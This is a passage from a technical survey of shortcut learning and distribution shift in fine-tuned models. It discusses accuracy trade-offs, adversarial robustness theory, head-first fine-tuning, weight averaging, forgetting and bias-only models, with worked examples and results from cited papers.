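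Suppose a task has two equally common labels, and the task signal and the shortcut each indicate one of them. The task signal is right 80 percent of the time, so it shifts the log-odds by log 4, or about 1.4, toward the label it indicates. The shortcut is right 90 percent of the time and shifts them by about 2.2. The shortcut outweighs the task signal whenever they disagree, so the best in-domain predictor always follows the shortcut and is 90 percent accurate. If the shortcut's correlation with the label reverses, that predictor's accuracy falls to 10 percent. The invariant predictor, which uses only the task signal, is 80 percent accurate in both cases.

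The ten-point loss comes entirely from the 26 percent of examples on which the shortcut and the task signal disagree. The shortcut is right on 18 of those 26 percentage points, and the task signal is right on the other 8.

If the task signal is right 95 percent of the time, it contributes log 19, or about 2.9, and the shortcut can no longer outweigh it, so both predictors give the same answers and score 95 percent. The table shows both cases, with log loss in bits (lower is better).

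| Task signal right | Predictor | In-domain accuracy (%) | Accuracy after reversal (%) | In-domain log loss | Log loss after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Best in-domain | 90 | 10 | 0.36 | 2.18 |
| 80% | Best invariant | 80 | 80 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 95% | Best in-domain | 95 | 95 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| 95% | Best invariant | 95 | 95 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

In the 95 percent case, ignoring the shortcut still raises in-domain log loss by 0.12 bits. If the shortcut reverses, the model that uses it keeps the same accuracy, but its log loss becomes almost five times as high because its confidence is now often misplaced. This matters to anyone who uses the model's probabilities as well as its answers.

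The example also assumes that the task signal is equally strong everywhere, which is rarely true of real text. Suppose instead that the content settles the label on 90 percent of examples and gives no information about it on the other 10 percent. The invariant predictor still scores 95 percent overall, since it guesses right on half of the unclear examples. A model that uses the shortcut on those examples gets 90 percent of them right, so it scores 99 percent overall. Its accuracy falls to 91 percent if the shortcut reverses. Ignoring the shortcut now lowers in-domain accuracy by four points. The size of the loss depends on how many examples have a task signal weaker than the shortcut, and average accuracy doesn't show how many there are.

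Experiments with simple artificial data roughly match the theory. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced Colored MNIST, a test in which handwritten digits are red or green and the colour predicts the label better than the digit does. The best possible invariant model scores 75 percent both in training and at test. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) used a similar task with two features. One predicted the label correctly 75 percent of the time in every dataset, while the other did so 95 percent of the time in one training set, 70 percent in another and only 10 percent at test. Test accuracy was 9.9 percent with ordinary training and 74.9 percent with training for invariance.

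### Can a cleverer predictor have both?

In the balanced example, no predictor can use the shortcut to beat *q* in-domain and still match *q* after a reversal. In an equal mixture of the training data and the reversed data, the shortcut is right half the time, so it carries no information and no predictor can beat the 80 percent that *q* scores. A predictor's accuracy on the mixture is the average of its accuracies on the two datasets, so for each point it gains above 80 percent in-domain, it must fall at least one point below 80 percent after the reversal.

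*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) proves a more general version of this result. If a predictor performs better than the invariant predictor when the shortcut and the label are positively correlated, it performs worse than the invariant predictor when they are negatively correlated. The proof does not cover inputs with features that depend jointly on the label and the shortcut.

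The argument assumes that the predictor stays fixed. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* shows that a predictor can recover most of the loss if it can adjust to unlabelled data from the new source. Its method first gives each new example a provisional label, drawn at random with the probability that the stable feature implies. In the two-feature task, these labels are right 62.5 percent of the time. Among the examples whose shortcut value used to indicate label 1, about 40 percent receive a provisional 1. Given the known error rate, this means that only 10 percent of these examples truly have label 1. The shortcut has therefore reversed, and the method can use it the other way round. The method scored 89.2 percent, against a best possible 90.

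This needs a batch of unlabelled test data and a stable predictor with accurate probabilities. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* describes the need for such a predictor as perhaps the greatest practical obstacle. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, all the methods the paper compared did about equally well once properly tuned.

A stricter definition of invariance can make the loss larger. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) shows that when a label and an attribute are correlated, there may be no internal representation that keeps all the information about the label and none about the attribute. If most nurses in the data are women, even a perfect nurse detector's output is evidence of gender. Removing all evidence of gender would therefore reduce the accuracy of a model that never used gender. The predictor *q* doesn't have this problem, because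 it only has to ignore the shortcut as an input.

### What a lower in-domain score means

An in-domain test set contains the same artifacts as the training set, so a model can score higher by using them. In the 80/90 example, the model that scores 90 percent uses only the shortcut, while the model that scores 80 percent uses only the content. A lower in-domain score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is worse at the task. Schuster and colleagues' claim-only model for FEVER gives an idea of how much accuracy a model can get from such cues.

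*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found a pattern of this kind in two models that answer questions about images, with 11 and 7 billion parameters. As the share of fine-tuning examples containing a misleading cue was raised from zero to 100 percent, accuracy rose on images with kinds of misleading cue that were absent from fine-tuning, and fell on ordinary images. The paper suggests that shortcuts had been helping the models on the ordinary images. That is plausible, but a model that had only learned to avoid the most obvious answer would show the same pattern.

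The theory also predicts a larger loss where the content is harder to judge, and Matton and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. On test data where the shortcut still worked, they measured the chance that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Training on data with a balanced shortcut instead of a strong one lowered that chance from 0.99 to 0.96 for telling attorneys from paralegals, and from 0.96 to 0.79 for checking solutions to maths problems.

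Counting the examples that contain a shortcut can give an upper limit on the unavoidable loss from suppressing it. By McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's counts, only 0.6 percent of MNLI's training pairs have complete word overlap. If the in-domain test set has a similar share, a model that stops using complete overlap can lose at most about 0.6 points on those pairs, even if it gets them all wrong. If a method loses three points on MNLI, most of that loss must then come from other pairs. The method may have suppressed broader cues that helped in-domain, such as partial overlap, or it may have damaged the model's use of the task signal.

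The lost accuracy is still real. If the data in use resemble the training data, the shortcut supplies extra correct answers, and a user would notice losing them.

### When invariance costs nothing, or helps

These limits come from comparing the best possible predictors, and a real fine-tuned model is less accurate than either. Makar and colleagues focus on tasks where the task signal alone is enough for the best in-domain accuracy, but a model learns the shortcut because it is easier to represent. On such tasks, discouraging the shortcut need not lower in-domain accuracy.

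Suppressing a shortcut may even raise accuracy when data are scarce. One method reweights the training examples so that shortcut and label become unrelated, then penalises the model if its internal representation differs between shortcut values. For linear models, this penalty has been shown to rule out many candidate predictors, but not the best invariant one, on data where shortcut and label are unrelated. Training then needs fewer examples to find a good predictor. However, the reweighting makes the estimates noisier.

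The quality of the task signal also depends on the model. A careful reader may be able to determine the label from a passive sentence that gives a small network only weak evidence. Ignoring overlap would then be like the 80 percent case for the small network, but might be like the 95 percent case for a larger one. This would explain the pattern Yuan and colleagues suggested for MNLI, in which only weaker models face the conflict.

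### The parallel dispute about adversarial attacks

Researchers have had a similar debate about adversarial robustness. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a classification task in which robustness and accuracy are certain to conflict. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature equals *y* with probability *p*, say 0.95. Each of *d* other features is only weakly related to the label, following a normal distribution with mean η*y* and standard deviation 1. But if η is at least 3/√*d*, the sign of their average equals *y* more than 99 percent of the time.

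An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η barely affects the first feature, but moves all the faint ones to where they would be for the opposite label. For any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ, the theorem then states that

accuracy under attack ≤ δ · *p* / (1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.95, a classifier with 99 percent accuracy on ordinary data can have at most 19 percent accuracy under attack, and one with 96 percent accuracy on ordinary data can have at most 76 percent under attack.

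The first feature is wrong on a fraction 1 − *p* of the examples, so a classifier with a total error of δ can misclassify at most a fraction δ/(1 − *p*) of them. It must therefore have learned to follow the faint features when they disagree with the first. An attacker can then take an example where the first feature is right and flip the faint ones. The result looks just like an example of the opposite class whose first feature is wrong, so the classifier follows the faint features and gives the wrong answer. The faint features play the same role as the 90 percent shortcut, except that the attacker reverses them one input at a time.

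More data can't remove this conflict, because it is a property of the data distribution. Tsipras and colleagues also trained image classifiers to resist attacks. This training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on handwritten digits, but lowered it when there were many.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that classes of real images do not overlap as they do in the artificial task. In that task, the same input can occur with either label, because the first feature is sometimes wrong and a normal distribution covers every value. Yang and colleagues measured the distance between each image and the nearest image of another class in four datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the smallest distance was 0.212, while a standard attack moves an image by at most 0.031. In the other three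 datasets, the smallest distance was also more than twice the size of the attack, after Yang and colleagues removed a handful of duplicates and badly labelled images.

They then proved that such a gap, with every two classes at least 2*r* apart, is enough for a classifier to be perfectly accurate and stay so under any attack of size *r*. The classifier assigns each input to the class whose nearest point is closest. This works because moving an input by up to *r* can't bring it closer to another class than to its own.

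The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not how to learn it from a finite sample, since it uses the full extent of each class. In Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, ordinary training scored 93.8 percent on clean images and zero under attack. Before they modified any methods, the one that did best under attack scored 84.5 percent on clean images and 48.6 percent under attack. All the robust methods did much better on their training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap. On photographs of house numbers, it also improved both clean and under-attack scores for each robust method they tried. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalize well.

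The two papers are compatible. Tsipras and colleagues prove that the conflict is unavoidable for some data, and Yang and colleagues give good evidence that it is avoidable for common image datasets at common attack sizes. For shifted text, the equivalent of well-separated classes is a task signal that is enough to determine the label. Distances between images don't show how often sentence pairs contain such a signal.

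### Equal in-domain scores, different solutions

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, analyse the case where the task signal and the shortcut can both fit the training data, as in Gao and colleagues' arithmetic task. They write a model as the sum of a structured part, which behaves similarly on both distributions, and a shortcut part, which can fit the training distribution but fails to fill the gaps left by the structured part elsewhere. The number *k* counts how many steps of computation the model may take before answering. Training minimises squared error plus a penalty on each part. Under their assumptions:

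- In-domain error ≤ δₖ
- *C*₁εₖ ≤ OOD error ≤ *C*₂(εₖ + ρₖ)

Here δₖ is the lowest in-domain error plus penalty that the shortcut part could reach alone, and εₖ is the lowest in-domain error that the structured part could reach alone. ρₖ bounds the penalty on the best structured solution, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants. A good shortcut alone therefore guarantees a low in-domain error, but the OOD error can be low only if the structured part is good.

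In their numerical example, each input is a list of eight numbers, all +1 or −1, and the right answer is twice the second number. The first number is always +1 in training and −1 at test. The shortcut part is a lookup table, which can store the training answers but has no entries for the test inputs. The structured part can multiply a number by at most 1.1 at each step, so it needs eight steps to double it. In-domain error is below 0.006 with one or more steps. Out-of-distribution error is at least 0.81 with one step and at most 0.056 with eight or more.

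Xue and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve polynomial equations, rewarding only correct final answers. In-domain accuracy peaked when the model's reasoning was limited to 256 tokens, then fell slightly at higher limits. Accuracy on mixed arithmetic, a different kind of problem, kept rising up to a limit of 4,096 tokens. With small limits, the model learned to answer with little intermediate reasoning.

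So a model can become much more robust with almost no loss of in-domain accuracy if the structured solution fits the training data as well as the shortcut does. However, the theorem depends on a penalty that is larger for the shortcut than for the structured part, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that some natural-looking shortcuts may avoid this penalty. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on in-domain error, so it doesn't cover cases like the 80/90 example, where the task signal can't match the shortcut's in-domain accuracy no matter how long the model computes.

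## Can fine-tuning keep the pretrained model's robustness?

Fine-tuning can keep much of the pretrained model's robustness on image tasks and some of it on text tasks. The unavoidable losses described above come from the data. Fine-tuning can also lower OOD accuracy because of how it changes the pretrained weights, even when a single rule is right on both the old data and the new. A better procedure can avoid this loss. The remedies in this section are meant only to change the pretrained model less, and they don't require knowing which shortcut the training data contain.

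### How fine-tuning distorts good features

For fine-tuning, experimenters attach a classifier, called the head, whose weights are usually random at first. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight in the network, with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained part and trains only the head.

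They analysed a model simple enough for exact results:

prediction = *v* · *Bx*

Here *x* is the input, the matrix *B* is the pretrained part that turns it into a few features, and *v* is the head. Let *X* hold the training inputs, one per row, and *Y* the right answers. With squared error, the gradient that full fine-tuning uses to change *B* is

2*v* (*XBᵀv* − *Y*)ᵀ *X*

The bracket is the model's current error. A random head makes large errors at first, so the updates to *B* are large even if the features were already good. The last factor, *X*, limits the directions of those updates. If a direction *u* is perpendicular to every training input, then *Xu* = 0 and the features along *u* never change. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

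As a small example of the damage, suppose each input is a pair of numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the right answer is 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂. Pretraining has already found the perfect feature, *x*₁ + *x*₂, but *x*₂ is 0 in every training example.

- Linear probing learns to double the feature, which gives the right answer everywhere.
- Full fine-tuning, with the head starting at zero, changes the head and the *x*₁ part of the feature together until their product is 2. The head ends at about 1.25 and the feature at about 1.6*x*₁ + *x*₂, so the model predicts 2*x*₁ + 1.25*x*₂.

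Both models are perfect in-domain, but for the input (0, 1), the fine-tuned model predicts 1.25 when the answer is 2. Stopping early wouldn't help, because its prediction for that input starts at 0 and rises toward 1.25 during training. If the head had started at 2, the training error would have been zero from the beginning, and training would not have changed the parameters.

The general theorem gives a lower bound on the OOD error at every moment of full fine-tuning:

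√(OOD error) ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √*k*) · min(φ, φ²/‖*w*‖) / (1 + ‖*w*‖)² − ε ]

The two important terms are φ, which measures how badly the starting head is aligned with the ideal one, and ε, the error in the pretrained features. The bound is positive when the features are good and the head is poor. (Of the rest, *k* is the number of features, *w* is the true weight vector, θ is the largest angle between the pretrained features and the directions missing from training, and σ is the smallest mean squared size of OOD inputs along any direction.)

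When the pretrained features are imperfect, full fine-tuning has an advantage in-domain because it can adjust them to fit the training data. Choosing between the two procedures therefore involves a trade-off, even though the data contain no conflict.

### Head-first fine-tuning on ten image shifts

The theory suggests an easy fix: training the head alone first, then fine-tuning the whole model. Kumar and colleagues tested all three procedures on six image datasets with ten out-of-distribution test sets.

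| Procedure | Average in-domain accuracy (%) | Average OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

On average, head-first fine-tuning avoids the trade-off. It is nearly ten points more accurate than full fine-tuning on out-of-distribution data and no less accurate in-domain. The exception was a dataset of satellite images, where its in-domain accuracy was 51.8 percent, compared with 56.5 percent for full fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the pretrained features suited that task poorly.

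Full fine-tuning did worse than head-only training on eight of the ten distribution shifts. The two exceptions were re-creations of the original test sets, where full fine-tuning should do little harm under the theory because the new images resemble the training images. On one of these, CIFAR-10.1, full fine-tuning scored 92.3 percent and head-only training scored 82.7 percent. Full fine-tuning also did better on out-of-distribution animal photographs when the researchers switched to a weaker pretrained network, scoring 71 percent compared with 66 percent for head-only training.

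Even when they used the OOD test data to choose the best stopping point and learning rate, OOD accuracy averaged 61.3 percent with full fine-tuning and 67.1 percent with head-only training. This fits the claim that early stopping can't repair the distortion. The feature measurements are weaker evidence for the mechanism. On the animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of in-domain images by 0.0188 on average and those of OOD images by 0.0167. In-domain features moved more, as predicted, but the gap is only 11 percent, whereas in the small example the features along the untrained direction don't move at all. Training the head first reduced both movements to about 0.001.

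Head-only training is not reliably robust. In Li and colleagues' study of 231 fine-tuned image models, linear probing had the lowest accuracy on unseen styles of image, 61 percent, and full fine-tuning had the highest, 73 percent. The other five strategies were not far apart. Poorly suited pretrained features could explain this, since Kumar and colleagues also found full fine-tuning more robust than linear probing when they used their weaker network.

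For language models, the support for head-first training is mostly theoretical. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) analyses it with an approximation in which a network's output changes linearly with its weights. Training the head first makes it more accurate and also makes its weights larger. With larger head weights, a smaller change in the features is enough to produce a given change in the output, so the fine-tuning that follows changes the features less.

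### Robustness that peaks midway through training

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured the effective robustness of image models after every pass through the training data. Effective robustness is how far a model's out-of-distribution accuracy exceeds what the usual trend predicts from its in-domain accuracy. In pretrained models, it rose, peaked partway through fine-tuning and then fell back. In models trained from random weights, it never rose much. The peak was higher in models pretrained on larger and more varied image collections.

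It is easy to misread this as a fall in OOD accuracy, but in these experiments both accuracies kept rising. Their fitted trend for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 is

logit(OOD accuracy) = 0.83 · logit(in-domain accuracy) − 0.47

which predicts 82.6 percent OOD at 92 percent in-domain, and 91.8 percent at 97. Imagine a model that has 92 percent in-domain and 85 percent OOD accuracy midway, and 97 and 91.8 percent at the end. It has lost all of its 2.4 points of effective robustness and gained almost seven points of OOD accuracy. Anyone choosing between the two checkpoints should prefer the final one. What disappears is the special benefit of pretraining, and it doesn't always disappear completely. Some was left at the end on ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, sculptures and other renditions, and on ObjectNet, which has objects photographed at odd angles.

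Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep the robustness benefit, but none worked. Fine-tuning on only the hardest examples raised peak robustness but lowered the final in-domain accuracy. They also matched the ten CIFAR-10 classes to pretraining classes so that they could keep the pretrained head instead of using a random one, but this made no significant difference. That is some evidence that a random head isn't the only cause of the loss, though CIFAR-10.1 closely re-creates CIFAR-10, and Kumar and colleagues expect distortion to do little damage on such test sets.

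### Averaging the old and new weights

The most successful remedy on images is also one of the simplest. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned a model in the ordinary way and then averaged its weights with the original ones. They call the method WiSE-FT. With θ₀ for the pretrained weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned weights, the final weights are

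θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

where α runs from 0 (the pretrained model) to 1 (the fine-tuned model). They recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the new data. The method adds no cost to training or use.

Most of their experiments used CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and captions from the web. CLIP can classify an image "zero-shot", without fine-tuning, by choosing the best-fitting caption from a list of options such as "a photo of a lemon". The table gives results for a large CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet, with OOD accuracy averaged over five shifts.

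| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Head only | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |

The averaged model is more accurate than either of the two models it averages, both in-domain and out-of-distribution (OOD). On six further distribution shifts, including ones in satellite images and wildlife photographs, its OOD accuracy was 1.7 to 23.2 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, and its in-domain accuracy was at most 0.3 points lower.

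The third row also bears on the random-head explanation, because the starting head in that experiment was not random. Wortsman and colleagues began full fine-tuning from CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which was already 76.6 percent accurate, and OOD accuracy still fell by almost five points.

Nobody fully understands why averaging works. When only the head changes, averaging the weights is mathematically the same as averaging the two models' outputs. Wortsman and colleagues found that the pretrained model was more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, so the average tends to follow the model better suited to the image. When the whole network changes, averaging the weights is no longer equivalent to averaging the outputs. Averaging two networks trained from separate random starts usually gives chance accuracy. The pretrained and fine-tuned networks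 share a starting point, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between their weights, but researchers don't yet know why.

Tuning the training settings was a poor substitute for averaging. Two learning rates that gave ImageNet scores within 0.3 points of each other gave OOD scores up to 8 points apart, so one couldn't tell from the in-domain score which model was more robust. Wortsman and colleagues also tried penalizing the squared distance from the original weights during training, but no penalty strength matched the best results from averaging.

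Averaging doesn't remove every conflict. Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, varied α for a mid-sized CLIP model and found the best in-domain accuracy at 0.5 and the best OOD accuracy at 0.3. Choosing 0.3 put in-domain accuracy 3.6 percent below its peak, and choosing 0.5 put OOD accuracy 1.6 percent below its peak. For that model, full fine-tuning scored 81.3 percent in-domain and 53.7 OOD, while a weight average scored 82.5 and 60.6. Averaging at a sensible α therefore beats full fine-tuning on both measures, but getting the last point or two of OOD accuracy would reduce in-domain accuracy to around 79 percent, below the full fine-tuning score.

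Zhu and colleagues proposed choosing the mixing weight separately for each image:

1. Collect the training images that the fine-tuned model gets right and the pretrained model gets wrong.
2. For a new image, measure the distance *d* from its features to that collection, using the *k*-th nearest member.
3. Average the two models' output probabilities, giving the fine-tuned model the weight 1 / (1 + exp((*d* − *a*)/*b*)), where *a* and *b* are constants chosen on in-domain data.

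Fine-tuning probably helped on images close to the collection, so the fine-tuned model counts for more on those images. On the mid-sized CLIP model, this method scored 82.3 percent in-domain and 61.8 percent OOD. It beat averaging the outputs with a fixed weight on both measures (82.2 and 60.2), which fits the paper's claim that the method avoids the trade-off. Compared with averaging the models' weights, however, it gained 1.2 points OOD and lost 0.2 in-domain. That loss may be noise, but the method also needs two models at prediction time, while weight averaging needs one.

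All of these results come from image tasks. The method also requires a pretrained model that can already attempt the task, such as a language model that answers in words. BERT with a new classifier doesn't qualify, because the new head has no meaningful θ₀. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied WiSE-FT to language models fine-tuned to reason about mathematics. The averaged models were more likely to produce at least one correct answer in several attempts. This result concerns the variety of a model's answers and provides little evidence about performance on shifted data.

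### Penalties and frozen layers on text

The best direct test on text comes from Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*. They turned each MNLI pair into a fill-in-the-blank prompt, with the premise, a blank and then the hypothesis. RoBERTa-large fills the blank with "yes", "maybe" or "no", so it needs no new head and they could test it before any fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned it on 512 examples per label, repeated this with five random samples of the data, and took the median result.

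One remedy they tried was a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights. If θᵢ is a weight and θᵢ* its pretrained value, training minimises

α · (ordinary loss) + (1 − α) · (λ/2) · Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and α, which has nothing to do with the α in WiSE-FT, shifts the emphasis toward the ordinary loss as training goes on. The other remedy was to freeze the lower layers. The QQP and PAWS columns give F1, a score that combines how many of the true paraphrases a model finds with how many of its "paraphrase" answers are right.

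| Method | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | QQP (F1) | PAWS (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 |
| New random head | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 |
| Prompt | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 |
| Prompt, lowest 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 78.6 | 35.6 |
| Prompt with penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 |

Avoiding a random head raised every score by one to three points, both in-domain and OOD (compare the second and third rows). This is the direction Kumar and colleagues' theory predicts. But most of the drop from the first row remained. In the word-overlap category of HANS, median accuracy on non-entailed pairs fell below 10 percent with enough training data.

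The likely reason is that the model learns the shortcut from the training data. Utama and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the number of passes through the data, and concluded that the number of different examples matters more than the number of training steps. Because the data contain so few counterexamples, a model is likely to learn the shortcut even if the updates to its features are small.

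The penalty recovered 5.4 points on HANS but lost 1.6 on MNLI, so by the standard used here it didn't avoid the trade-off. It did better on QQP, gaining 7.5 points on PAWS and losing 0.6 in-domain. The results on SNLI were similar, with a gain of 5.3 points on a challenge set of scrambled sentences and a loss of 0.5 in-domain. Losses that small could be noise. The fine-tuned model still wasn't very robust, and even the original model's 62.6 percent on HANS was not far above chance. A penalty on distance also discourages weight changes whether they help the model learn the task or the shortcut.

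Freezing layers was less dependable. With 18 layers frozen, the HANS score nearly returned to its original level, but MNLI accuracy fell by almost eight points. On the scrambled sentences, the model with those layers frozen scored 45.3 percent, compared with 50.1 percent for ordinary prompt-based fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning without Distortion*, a workshop paper on BERT and CLIP, argues that tuning selected parts such as the head or the word embeddings preserves pretrained information and improves OOD accuracy. Utama and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of parts matters a great deal when the data contain a strong shortcut.

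### Forgetting old tasks is a different failure

Recent work on large language models has mostly asked whether fine-tuning makes a model forget earlier abilities. Forgetting is easy to confuse with poor OOD robustness, which is failure on shifted versions of the new task. For example, a model fine-tuned on MNLI shows forgetting if it can no longer write code, and poor OOD robustness if it fails on HANS. Both can result from damage to pretrained features, so a fix for one might help with the other, but this has to be tested.

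Andreassen and colleagues found, in a test on images, that preventing forgetting was not enough to preserve robustness. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR-10, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69 to 39 percent. When they mixed ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data, a technique called replay, ImageNet accuracy fell only to 63 percent. But replay did not improve the network's effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1.

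Training only a small number of parameters can still change a model's behaviour substantially. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on five text-generation tasks such as simplifying a passage or writing a headline. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. These added weights made up less than half a percent of each model's size, and each task had only 1,000 training examples, but average scores on six general benchmarks still fell by 15.4 points. The largest model's score fell from 68.3 to about 47, slightly below the smallest model's score before training.

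Their remedy has two parts. One is replay, using web text similar to what the model probably saw in pretraining, since the real pretraining data are rarely public. The other is a penalty on the model's outputs:

loss = ordinary loss + β · KL(fine-tuned model ‖ original model)

KL divergence measures how differently two models distribute probability over possible answers, and it is zero when they agree exactly. The table shows averages over the four models.

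| Replayed texts per training example | β | Points lost on general benchmarks | Points gained on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

With both parts and a small β, the models forgot roughly a seventh as much and learned the new task just as well. A larger β by itself nearly stopped the forgetting but also held back learning. Riemer and colleagues argue that the penalty should also make a model ignore spurious features, because it limits how much information about the input can affect the output. Their experiments measure only forgetting, so they don't test this claim. The penalty pulls the model toward its original answers on every input, so it can protect against a shortcut only if the original model didn't already follow it.

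The choice between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also affects forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce answers written by others, whereas reinforcement learning has it produce its own answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. At equal accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left performance on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it substantially.

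Shenfeld and colleagues trace the difference to how much each method changes the model's output distribution. Suppose a model has to name any even digit, and at first it gives probability 0.5 to "4", 0.3 to "8" and 0.2 to odd digits. Rewarding its correct answers leads toward 0.625 for "4" and 0.375 for "8", which is the closest distribution to the original that is always right. Supervised training on a dataset where the answer is always "2" also uses only correct answers, but it forces a much larger change. The researchers built a small image task of this kind and measured KL(original model ‖ fine-tuned model) on the new task. This divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, and for 71 percent in their language-model experiments. The size of the change in the weights accounted for only 34 to 58 percent in the image task.

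The training algorithm mattered little. In the image task, supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers closest to the original model's outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that supervised training can do equally well if it uses answers to which the original model already assigns high probability.

None of this establishes that reinforcement learning keeps a model robust to shortcuts. If a model can earn full reward by using either a shortcut or the task signal, a method that favours solutions close to the original model will keep whichever one that model was closer to using. Xue and colleagues' language model, which also learned from rewards for correct answers, was less robust at low token limits.

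### When fine-tuning makes a language model more robust

In two 2026 studies, ordinary fine-tuning often made large language models more robust to altered prompts. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, always with the same instruction. Choi then measured sensitivity to wording as the standard deviation of the scores across paraphrases of that instruction. Fine-tuning reduced this sensitivity by 54 to 71 percent in the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model was much less sensitive to begin with, and fine-tuning did not reliably change its sensitivity.

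*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) found a change in the same direction in models that write code. The original models solved 26.1 percent of problems on the first attempt and lost an average of 78.2 percent of that score when the researchers perturbed the prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score on unperturbed prompts to 30.9 percent and cut the average loss to 12.8 percent of that score. Fine-tuning on perturbed prompts cut the loss further, to 8.2 percent, but gave a slightly lower score on unperturbed prompts than ordinary fine-tuning, at 29.9 percent.

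These models improved on both measures because they were not yet good at the task, and learning it made them less dependent on exact wording. The altered prompts also don't reverse any cue that predicted the answer in training. HANS and PAWS do reverse such cues, and learning the task from more examples made Utama and colleagues' model less robust on them.

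## What is lost by training less on examples a shortcut can solve?

Training less on examples a shortcut can solve usually lowers in-domain accuracy, often by one to four points for BERT on MNLI and by more on datasets where the shortcut solves most of the training examples. These examples also contain the task signal, so a model that trains less on them also learns less about the task. The size of the loss depends on how a method treats these examples and on how many others the model can learn from.

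### Finding the easy examples

The penalties and averages in the previous section can be used without knowing the shortcut, but the methods here start from a bias-only model, a weak classifier whose input contains little besides the shortcut. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) built a bias-only model for word overlap in MNLI using a linear classifier with five features, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. For FEVER, the usual bias-only model is given the claim without the evidence. If a bias-only model assigns the right label a high probability, the shortcut is probably enough to solve that example.

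The "probably" is needed because a weak classifier can also learn some of the task signal. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, trained three bias-only models that scored between 52.5 and 66.1 percent on MNLI, where always giving the most common label scores 35.4 percent. The most accurate one adds up word vectors and ignores word order, but the sum still carries some rough information about what the sentences mean.

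The crudest way to use a bias-only model is to delete every training example it gets right. When He and colleagues did this, BERT's MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5 percent to between 51.7 and 65.5, depending on the bias-only model. Deletion can also reverse the shortcut. If it removes most of the high-overlap entailments, most of the remaining high-overlap examples are non-entailments. After deletion based on hand-crafted overlap features, BERT's F1 on HANS pairs with reordered words was 10.0 for entailment and 66.0 for non-entailment. A model that always answered "non-entailment" would get 0 and 66.7.

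### Reweighting and product of experts

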